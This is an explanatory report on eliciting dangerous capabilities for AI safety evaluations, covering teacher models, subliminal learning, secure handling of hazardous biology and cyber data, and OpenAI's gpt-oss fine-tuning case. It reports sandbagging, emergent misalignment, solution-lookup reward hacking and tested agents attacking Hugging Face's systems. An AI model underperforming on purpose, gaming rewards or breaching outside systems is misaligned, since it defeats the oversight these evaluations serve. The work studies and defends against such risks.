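A student that agreed with its teacher on every question would have the teacher's accuracy and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the teacher's errors. For example, if a teacher is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, the student must repeat the teacher's errors on at least 15% of questions. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging for evaluators of very capable models.

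Copying also grew worse with training. When the student was much more capable than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered on the language tasks by 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because finding the peak requires correct answers that nobody would have for a superhuman model. An evaluator with a few dozen expert-checked protocols could legitimately use them to decide when to stop, as long as those protocols are kept out of the final test.

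*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives similar advice based on theory. Its bounds on the student's error imply that the weak teacher should generalise well and be well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student can outperform the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

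The effect of the teacher's own level is less clear. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image-recognition benchmark, the share of the performance gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher dropped further behind the student. The chess results followed the same pattern. But on the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap, even though they were further ahead of the teacher.

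Most of these experiments used labels, whereas elicitation usually needs worked solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment with Llama 7B is closer to elicitation because the teacher wrote whole answers, and in that experiment the student often ended far below its ceiling. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic for abilities beyond the human level. Their models' pretraining data included plenty of competent human work, and an ability that no human text displays may be harder to elicit.

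The teacher's weakness matters less if the evaluator has a reliable grader, since even mediocre demonstrations can get expert iteration or RL started.

#### The Claude 3 evaluation

Anthropic used a weaker teacher in 2024. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, its evaluations report on Claude 3 Opus describes fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit its abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. They object that Claude 3 may have responded to this training as the locked models did to training on Llama 7B's answers. Anthropic would then have seen an improvement without being able to tell how much further the model could have gone, so a score below a danger threshold is weaker evidence that the model's abilities are below it.

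Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design and on two of four sets of biology and medical questions. Anthropic took both results as signs of possible under-elicitation. It also thought better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of Opus's failures on the cyber tasks.

This objection has several replies. Anthropic wrote that its thresholds included extra margin for imperfect elicitation, and Claude 3 Opus seems to have been some way below them in cybersecurity. The cyber threshold required the model to succeed at least once in five attempts in two of six classes of task, and without hints it made no meaningful progress in any of them. Anthropic also tested a version that refused less, and repeated the evaluations over several rounds as its elicitation improved. Its biological assessment included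 a trial comparing people using the model with people using only internet search, and Anthropic believed the gain in accuracy was minor. An earlier Claude was probably a better teacher for Claude 3 than Llama 7B was for the locked models, although nobody has published a comparison.

The most important reply is that weak elicitation can be fine if the safety margin is large enough. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post from AI Lab Watch, accepts this but adds that the difference between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict, so developers have little choice but to use core techniques such as fine-tuning. A later correction to the post quotes Anthropic's admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers), though Anthropic believed the resulting gap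 was small.

Claude 3 may not have been dangerous, but the objection means that the margin had to cover an error of unknown size. Anthropic could have estimated that error by locking a copy of Claude 3 with a password and trying to unlock it with the earlier Claude's demonstrations. An easier check is to compare the fine-tuned target's scores with its teacher's. If the newer and generally stronger model scores lower, as Opus did against Claude 2.1 on some tests, the elicitation has almost certainly missed some of its capability.

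### What else the teacher passes on

#### Errors and refusals

A strong teacher model writes fluently even when its reasoning is wrong, so faulty reasoning behind a right answer can be harder to notice in its demonstrations than in the target model's own solutions. A teacher also makes the same mistake repeatedly, whereas twenty biologists would make different ones. If its demonstrations always treat stock solutions as fresh, the target will learn to do the same. Sampling from two unrelated teachers and reading the demonstrations where they disagree can expose these repeated mistakes.

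The teacher may refuse to answer questions on sensitive subjects. Outright refusals are easy to find, and the evaluator should exclude them so that the target doesn't learn to refuse. Partial refusals are harder to spot. A teacher may answer the general part of a question fully but become vague at the step that matters, and a rubric that rewards length and structure may still give the answer a high score. The target then learns to be vague at the same step, and its low score looks like missing knowledge. Harmless proxy tasks reduce the problem because they give the teacher less reason to refuse or be vague.

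#### Traits with no visible trace

A teacher model can pass on traits that do not appear in the text it writes. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the filtered sequences, which contained nothing but numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers got similar results with other animals, and with a teacher they had trained to be broadly misaligned.

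The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, cannot move the student away from the teacher overall. The data seem to carry statistical patterns that only a closely related model picks up, which is also why filtering by content does not remove them.

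A teacher that sandbags is a concern for elicitation because, if it shares a base model with the target, its demonstrations could in principle pass on the tendency to underperform, even if every solution in the training set is correct. Nobody has shown this for sandbagging, but it is a reason to take at least some demonstrations from people or from an unrelated model. Unrelated teachers also have a drawback, since their text is usually less familiar to the target.

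### Permission to train on a model's outputs

Providers of commercial models restrict training on their outputs. OpenAI's terms of use have barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have imposed similar restrictions. It is unclear how these terms apply to an evaluator who fine-tunes a model, tests it and then deletes it. If a developer does this to its own model using a rival's outputs, the rival may still regard it as developing a competing model, even though the fine-tuned version is not a product. Written permission from the provider settles the question. Using an open-weight teacher often avoids it. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation.

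In February 2026, OpenAI complained to a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusations are right, a threat model that excludes a commercial teacher because its terms forbid distillation underestimates what well-resourced attackers can do.

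The dispute also affects evaluators, because thousands of similar requests for worked solutions look much like the traffic that providers are trying to block. An evaluator who has not arranged access in advance may lose the account halfway through collecting them. Some providers also hide a model's full reasoning or return only a summary of it, so solutions sampled from these models can omit the intermediate steps that made DeepSeek's samples so useful.

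## Handling hazardous training data safely

A leaked set of hazardous demonstrations could help an attacker even if they never train a model on it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when its prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. Precautions therefore have to start before anyone writes a demonstration and continue after the evaluation ends.

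### Asking whether a proxy would do

An evaluator can avoid most of the danger by training on proxy tasks, provided the improvement carries over to the hazardous tasks. Benchmark builders have the most experience writing material that is close to hazardous information without containing it.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. For example, a question might cover one component of a cyberattack and leave out the rest. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it at once. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped assess the benchmark against US export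 controls.

This process keeps complete answers away from malicious readers, but it uses a lot of expert time. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 per question, and a worked demonstration takes much longer to write and check than a multiple-choice question.

The team set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then used them to test the proxy. Two models scored about as well on these questions as on the published ones, both before and after the researchers trained them to forget hazardous biology. This suggests that a proxy can track hazardous factual knowledge. However, the test covered only two models, and the training removed knowledge instead of eliciting it. The training also damaged the models' knowledge of introductory virology, so both scores may have fallen because the models lost much of their knowledge of the subject.

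The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions, many based on problems from their own experiments. The questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm but, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), exclude explicitly hazardous material. They are still difficult enough that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

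#### The dispute over proxies

Supporters of proxies point out that many organisations can use the same test. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's description of the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. The AI Frontiers commentary, which presents the test from its makers' side, considers the VCT a reasonable proxy for useful ability because someone who can troubleshoot a virology experiment can use that skill for good or ill. It concedes that WMDP, which concentrates on theory, is more open to doubt.

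Critics reply that a proxy may leave out what makes the real task difficult. The Beam report treats the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 similarly calls written exercises "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios because they omit hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. In Anthropic's trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only basic internet resources. Every participant still made critical errors, so a large gain in partial credit can leave the whole task unsolved.

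Proxies can also make a model look less capable than it is, because the hazardous task may depend on a specialised fact that an attacker could look up.

For elicitation, a sensible compromise is to train on harmless proxy tasks and keep hazardous material for a small test set. Training may take hundreds of examples, but a few dozen test questions could show whether the improvement carries over to hazardous tasks. These questions can stay with one organisation, as the 122 WMDP questions did. Training on hazardous demonstrations is easier to justify if the model fails this test for reasons that harmless data cannot fix.

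### Grading the material

Precautions for handling hazardous data should depend on how much harm a leak could cause. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers a three-grade scheme that was designed for deciding which biology questions a model should refuse, but it also suits training data. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of consensus review.

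The highest grade, with 249 prompts, covers a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Marshall and colleagues would remove this material from training data and have models withhold it from everyone except vetted researchers who test safeguards. The middle grade, with 149 prompts, covers research methods that have notable potential for misuse but that verified scientists should be able to ask about. The remaining 144 prompts are harmless or concern commonly known facts about risky subjects, and models should answer them freely.

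*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data. Most biological data would fall into the lowest level and carry no restrictions. The highest level covers data that could teach a model how to make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their known natural forms. There is some evidence that such data matter. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did poorly on tasks about human-infecting viruses when its developers left the relevant viral genomes out of its training data. Later fine-tuning on such genomes made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen.

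Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses that need testing. They were considering newly created pathogen data, such as sequences and laboratory measurements, rather than written demonstrations. An evaluator can still ask the same question about a demonstration, since a dull table of conditions may teach a model more than an alarming paragraph about an outbreak.

The table below adapts these ideas to elicitation data.

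| Grade | Who may see it | Where training takes place | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subject material | Anyone on the project | The evaluator's normal systems | The dataset |
| Useful to both researchers and attackers | Vetted people who need it for their work | A restricted system that logs access | The method, totals and harmless samples |
| Could contribute to mass harm | A few named people, or a government agency | An isolated system, with checks on everything that leaves | A summary, after outside review |

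The evaluator should grade each demonstration and then grade the whole set once it is complete, because a collection can be more dangerous than any of its parts. Li and colleagues were able to publish questions about single components, but a training set that covered all the components and how they fit together might need the highest grade. Self-generated data need grading too. If expert iteration produces 12,800 attempts at a hazardous task, the grader will pick out the correct ones, and those may be more dangerous than anything the experts wrote.

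Experts will sometimes disagree about the grade. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, as saying that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it unresolved whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a wider range. When reviewers disagree, it is safer to start with the stricter grade, because the evaluator can relax it later but cannot recall a leaked file.

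### Checking the law

An evaluator should get legal advice before recruiting anyone, because the law may determine who can work on the project. Lawyers for the WMDP project considered the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations and Export Administration Regulations. These export rules can cover technical information as well as physical goods. Showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a reviewer's nationality may matter as much as where the data is stored.

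The rules are stricter for nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts data about their design unless the government has declassified it. The Act makes no general exception for private work, so a developer could not simply hire physicists to write demonstrations.

The rules for biological research have more gaps. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that US policy on dual-use research binds institutions that take government grants, while much of the private sector works under voluntary commitments. There may therefore be no biosecurity rule covering a written dataset that a private evaluator's own experts gave the highest grade, and the evaluator should not take the lack of a rule as a sign that the data are safe.

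### Limiting who sees the data

Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is an example of very strict separation. The agency has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a formal partnership since February 2024. It gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. This keeps sensitive nuclear information inside the government, but a developer that receives only summary figures cannot read the failed attempts, which is the first step in choosing elicitation data. The agency would have to diagnose the failures and prepare any training data itself.

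For most projects, it makes more sense to give each writer and reviewer access to only a few complete demonstrations than to split each demonstration among several experts. Splitting would keep any one expert from seeing a full answer, but nobody could then check whether the steps fit together. The engineers who run the training may not need to read any of the demonstrations.

Vetting people is also harder than checking their identities. Marshall and colleagues warn that people may share credentials or pretend to belong to an institution, and that knowing who someone is does not establish their intent. Limiting each person's access reduces the damage from a vetting mistake.

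#### Vendors and training services

Outside help increases the number of people and systems that handle the material. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, worked with Deloitte and Signature Science to develop virology tasks for Anthropic's 2025 evaluations. Deloitte also graded the plans in Anthropic's trial, and the participants came from Mercor and another supplier, SepalAI. In total, five outside organisations contributed to one part of a single assessment. None is known to have mishandled the material, but each has its own staff, accounts and devices to secure.

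Suppliers can reduce this exposure by providing experts without holding the data. The experts would log in to the evaluator's system, write their demonstrations there, and keep no copies. This is slower than exchanging files, and some experts may refuse to work that way.

Commercial fine-tuning services create a similar problem, because an evaluator who uploads a dataset may leave copies in the provider's storage, training logs and backups, and has no practical way to confirm their deletion. Distillation through a commercial model exposes the questions as well as the answers. For material in the highest grade, the evaluator should use hardware it controls or work inside the target developer's secure systems.

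### Storing and training in isolation

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments for especially sensitive data. Approved researchers run their code inside the environment and can take out only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already use such environments, including OpenSAFELY in England, which lets them analyse patient records without downloading them.

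An elicitation project could follow the same steps:

1. Staff load the demonstrations into an isolated system with no inbound internet connection and approve any software that it needs.
2. Each person signs in with a hardware key and sees only the files required for their work.
3. The system keeps a signed record of who opened or changed each file, and when.
4. The evaluator trains and tests the target model inside the system.
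5. A reviewer checks the results for hazardous content before releasing the scores.

Logs help investigators trace a leak, and automatic monitoring may catch one earlier, for example by flagging someone who downloads an unusual amount of data in the week before leaving the organisation. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoys, which are realistic but subtly impossible records that raise an alarm when someone opens them. Evaluators should keep decoys out of the training files, because the target model would learn their errors.

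These measures are expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect smaller laboratories to need public support for such environments. They also note that staff often resist detailed logging because it adds work. Monitoring produces false alarms until the operator knows what normal use looks like. Fine-tuning on a few hundred demonstrations should be easier to do in such an environment than training a biological model from scratch, but the target model's weights must be in the same place as the data. A developer is unlikely to send its unreleased weights to an outside laboratory, so the data will usually have to go to the developer.

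Access rules can slow legitimate research too. Committees that control access to genetic data funded by the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, so Bloomfield and colleagues call for guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a response to a related proposal, discusses how such rules would have worked in the first days of the pandemic.

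Several organisations have proposed similar systems. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would tie access to a tool's level of risk, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to both data and tools on its pandemic preparedness platform. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, sees managed access partly as a way to connect US biological data now scattered across incompatible collections. A shared system could make data easier for approved researchers to find, which would offset some of the burden of managed access.

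### Protecting the fine-tuned weights

The fine-tuned weights need at least as much protection as the data. A model can memorise parts of its training set, so someone who steals the weights could recover some of the demonstrations. The model can also answer follow-up questions and apply what it learned to problems that no expert wrote about. A model fine-tuned from a helpful-only version will rarely refuse.

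Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on high-hazard data. The same rule should cover intermediate versions and adapters, small files that store only the changes from fine-tuning. An adapter may fit on a memory stick, and anyone who has the original model can combine it with the adapter.

Casper and colleagues explain that releasing the weights would be irreversible. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies of published weights. This was one reason OpenAI withheld the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss.

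It is less clear how much a stolen dataset would help an attacker who already has an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack requiring thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether obtaining the training data is a meaningful obstacle. If it is, a leaked dataset removes one of the last barriers. If attackers can easily find or generate their own data, strict secrecy achieves less, although the leaked answers would still be more reliable because experts had checked them.

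### Containing cyber training environments

In cybersecurity, the practice environment can be as hazardous as the training text. A model that trains on capture-the-flag exercises runs commands, and RL rewards it for getting past defences. If the environment is connected to the internet, a successful attack may continue outside it. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, in 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

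The evaluator should block both inbound and outbound connections and supply software packages from a local copy. The environment should contain no real passwords or access keys, even for the evaluator's own systems. Before training starts, a separate team can try to reach an outside computer from inside the environment. During training, monitoring should automatically stop the run if a command tries to contact an address outside the exercise.

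Isolation makes some tasks less realistic, because an attacker could normally search the web and a model that can't may perform worse. A saved collection of web pages restores part of this ability without a live connection. The evaluator should also treat successful trajectories as hazardous data, because they may contain working attack code.

### Side effects of the material

#### Harm to the people who work on it

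Writing about a weapon for weeks can distress people even if a single document would not. Experts may also worry about their reputations, their legal position, or pressure from people who want their knowledge. Anthropic says it works only with data suppliers that follow its wellness standards for crowd workers, but a specialist's risks differ from those of someone who labels upsetting text.

The evaluator should describe the subject honestly before an expert agrees to take part, and let the expert stop without losing pay for completed work. Access to counselling and limits on daily exposure would also help. Marshall and colleagues thank a group of experts for writing prompts but do not name them, which makes the experts harder to target. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking the experts' qualifications, although an independent reviewer could do so in confidence.

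#### Broad changes in the model's behaviour

Narrow training on harmful data can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The trained model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice.

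This could distort an evaluation. A model that has learned to mislead users might put deliberate errors into its answers, which would lower its score even though it could still do the task. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge or that it was already sandbagging before training.

In good elicitation data, unlike Betley's, the demonstrations do what the user asked. Two of Betley's comparisons suggest that this reduces the risk. When the user in the examples requested insecure code for a computer security class, training did not cause the same broad misbehaviour. A model trained to comply with harmful requests also gave far fewer misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. Evaluators can therefore state the legitimate purpose of the work in the training prompts and use the same wording in the test. They should also remove demonstrations with hidden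 errors.

To check whether a problem remains, the evaluator can train one copy of the model on the hazardous demonstrations and a control copy on the same number of harmless ones, then give both the faulty protein assays and some general questions. If the first copy does much worse than the control on the assays or gives hostile answers to the general questions, its score on the hazardous test is unreliable.

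### Keeping or deleting the data

Evaluators have good reasons to keep a dataset. Two hundred demonstrations may have cost $195,000, and the next model will need testing too. An auditor may also want to inspect the data behind a disputed result. But the longer evaluators store the data, the more chances someone has to steal it, and a procedure that works may stay dangerous for decades.

The evaluator can delete the fine-tuned weights once the result is final and outside reviewers have finished, since the weights can easily be recreated from the original model and the data. The demonstrations could stay in encrypted offline storage until a date fixed in advance, when someone must either justify keeping them or delete them.

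Deletion has to include drafts, screen recordings, rejected demonstrations, model attempts, intermediate weights and backups. If the evaluator encrypts all of these from the start, destroying the keys makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups nobody remembers. Destroying the keys does not affect copies a contractor made outside the system, which is another reason to keep the work inside it.

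### Deciding what to publish

Secrecy makes an evaluation harder to trust. Li and colleagues released WMDP because they thought private tests were holding back research and covered too few routes to harm to make a low score reassuring. Casper and colleagues also argue for openness about methods and evaluations. With elicitation, outsiders can't tell from a low score alone whether the model or the training data was weak.

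Public models already answer dangerous questions, but their answers may be less reliable than demonstrations that experts have checked, so withholding the data can still deny an attacker something useful. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for ordinary users, but the researchers recorded only whether the model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct.

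Evaluators can publish much of their work without releasing the data. Marshall and colleagues reported that most of the models they tested answered every prompt on one high-risk theme, but withheld the theme's name so that attackers would not know where to look. They offer access on request for legitimate model evaluation. SecureBio redacts hazardous details from its reports and states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It does not let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings.

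SecureBio also keeps some test items entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the items it shares. It adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help it find leaked copies, and forbids companies from training on any part of its tests. These rules protect the tests' validity, but they also prevent developers from using SecureBio's questions as elicitation data.

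For a hazardous training set, the evaluator could publish the number of demonstrations, the experts' qualifications, the rejection rate, and the scores before and after training. It could also release a harmless set produced by the same process, such as the faulty protein assays. Other researchers could then repeat the training on the harmless set and measure how much it improves a model. Only a second team with access to the hazardous data could confirm the final score, so before the evaluator deletes anything, it should arrange for that team to repeat the run.

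## A worked case: the data used to test gpt-oss before release

OpenAI's account of testing gpt-oss-120b is one of the few public ones that follow a training set from the threat model to the final score. The model is the larger of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it for biology and cybersecurity to see whether an attacker could push it to the High threshold of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to High in it and had already trained on many software and research tasks.

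### The assumed attacker

The attacker in this threat model has technical skill, good RL infrastructure, and a large computing budget (the paper's example is seven figures in US dollars), and can collect data on harmful subjects. The attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Money alone may not separate these two cases. OpenAI puts the training run for gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, although it leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. The assumption therefore depends heavily on the attacker's lack of expertise. METR, which reviewed the method, notes that the threat model excludes, for example, a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

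Because this attacker can collect specialist data, OpenAI could fairly use almost any dataset it owned. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise to build than a novice has, but they think this helps them estimate the upper bound on what novices could gain. They also used OpenAI's internal RL software, which outsiders lack.

OpenAI had already tried the method on o4-mini, one of its proprietary models. This let outside reviewers read transcripts and criticise the data mixture before the experiments on gpt-oss. Other evaluators could do the same, since a trial on an older model exposes weak data while there is still time to replace it.

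### The biology data

Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on RL, so a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key could serve as training data without written-out reasoning. Apart from examples for removing refusals, the mixture came from four sources.

| Source | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Biology questions from GPQA, biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, cloning scenarios from LAB-Bench, and BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols |
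| OpenAI's internal sets | A biology translation set, a brainstorming set on tacit knowledge built with Gryphon Scientific, and multiple-choice questions on the naming, reactions and molecules of organic chemistry |
| Synthetic data | Protocols from the internet into which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had inserted errors |
| Data from an earlier product | Browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web research agent |

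Much of the data already existed. Benchmarks are a cheap source of expert-written questions, but once a model has trained on WMDP, its WMDP score is no longer a fair test. Gryphon Scientific contributed its experience working with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting and helped OpenAI write two of the tests.

The browsing tasks trained the model to find information online by alternating between reasoning, searching and reading the pages it found. OpenAI's earlier work had shown that web access substantially improved scores on biological risk tests. An attacker's model could look up facts in the same way, so the training did not have to supply every fact.

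Wallace and colleagues built the synthetic set to improve gpt-oss at debugging protocols, the task where it was furthest behind experts in their first experiments. They had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. A model can insert a wider range of errors than a program that changes numbers, such as the dilution in a protein assay, but the model's answer key is less certain. They do not report how many protocols the set contained, or whether biologists checked that the originals worked and that the errors would have spoiled the experiment.

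### The cybersecurity data

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, covering cryptography, reverse engineering, forensics, web applications and other subjects. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools installed. They divided the available challenges as follows.

| Exercises | Use |
|---|---|
| High school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges | Training |
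| Cybench, a public benchmark, without the few challenges that overlapped with the other sets | Deciding when to stop training |
| Professional challenges | Final test |
| Five simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that require a whole sequence of steps | Final test |

Using a separate set to decide when to stop kept the final test from influencing that decision. Dividing the challenges by difficulty also made the result depend on transfer from easier challenges to professional ones, which tends to weaken as the difficulty gap grows.

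Web access created another problem because the challenges came from public competitions, and people publish their solutions. RL would have rewarded the model as much for finding a solution page as for solving the challenge. The researchers had o3 search for every domain that hosted solutions or source code for the challenges, repeated the search several times, and blocked every domain it found. A second filter blocked any page that contained the hidden string or the name of the challenge, except for a few challenges named after common security terms. The researchers saw no cheating with the browser.

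OpenAI took similar precautions with two of its biology tests. It blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag suspicious transcripts, and had people review every flagged transcript.

### Biology results

The fine-tuned model improved substantially on many biology tests, but it still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. The table compares it with the expert baselines on OpenAI's four main tests.

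| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63% for an 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the experts' most common answer | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, with 108 short-answer questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | Below the baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench, with 52 questions on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the baseline |

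Part of the improvement came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it declined to give any, but it rarely refused the other three tests, which are mostly harmless proxies. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to browsing and the removal of refusals, which leaves a smaller role for the specialist data. They do not report a run without the inserted-error set, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that set helped.

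These tests are also small. The margin of error is up to about 12 points either way for a score of 30% on 52 questions, and about 9 points for a score of 40% on 108 questions. A model could fall a few points short of the expert baseline by chance, so the model's shortfall on both protocol tests is more persuasive than a shortfall on one would be. The baselines are uncertain too, because OpenAI's two documents describe the same 54% differently. The paper calls it the score of an 80th-percentile expert, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus and gives a median of 42%.

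OpenAI was reassured largely by comparing the fine-tuned model with o3, which it had already judged below High. In the paper, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the model averaged about the same as o3. The margin was narrower in biology than in cybersecurity because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

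Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which they had not fine-tuned. On most tests, at least one of these models scored close to the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

### Cybersecurity results

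The cyber training changed performance much less. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the original model's confidence interval. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the published intervals, which makes the small gain harder to distinguish from no gain. The paper's figure labels them as 95% intervals, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would make them 90% intervals. They also come from resampling the model's attempts at each challenge, so they do not show how much the score might change with a different set of challenges.

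#### Supervised fine-tuning on a precursor of o3

Wallace and colleagues also tried distillation. They ran an internal precursor of o3 on the high school and uncategorised challenges, kept only its successful attempts, and used them for SFT. The scores did not improve. They suspected that the unfamiliar style might be the problem, so they had gpt-oss reword every message and trained on the new version, but the scores still did not improve.

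Style is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Since gpt-oss was already close to o3 on the professional challenges, the teacher may have had little to teach it. Filtering for success also favours challenges that the teacher found easy, and gpt-oss already did well on the high school set. Demonstrations of harder challenges might have taught gpt-oss more, but the teacher would have produced fewer of them.

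#### More attempts instead of more data

An attacker could also give the model many attempts at each challenge. To estimate how many it would need, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to its scores:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how similar repeated attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 5% chance each time would solve 46% of challenges within 12 attempts. If α is 0.5, 12 attempts are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the share falls to 16%.

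Based on the fitted curve, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think that might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in a sandbox to find flaws in public code, but it would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

#### General weaknesses as the limit

Wallace and colleagues say the gains were small partly because browsing and removing refusals, which had helped most in biology, added little on the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Even after training, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

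The researchers also read the failed attempts and found mostly general weaknesses in working as an agent. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, made too little use of hints, and abandoned promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively in general agentic skills, so they were not surprised that training on a few hundred security challenges did little to correct these weaknesses.

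This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not correct the habits and measure the scores again. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, some of these failures, such as giving up too soon, would probably count as spurious, meaning that evaluators should fix them. If so, harmless trajectories that demonstrate persistence and time management might have helped more than additional security challenges. But habits that remained after so much earlier training may be hard to remove, in which case an attacker would struggle with them too.

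### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft, unpublished details of the training data, and a one-hour session with the paper's authors. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Within that time, any improvement to the data had to come mainly from existing or generated material.

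METR reported in October 2025 that OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to 8. The model card gives only combined figures for all the reviewers, with OpenAI acting on 11 of 22 recommendations.

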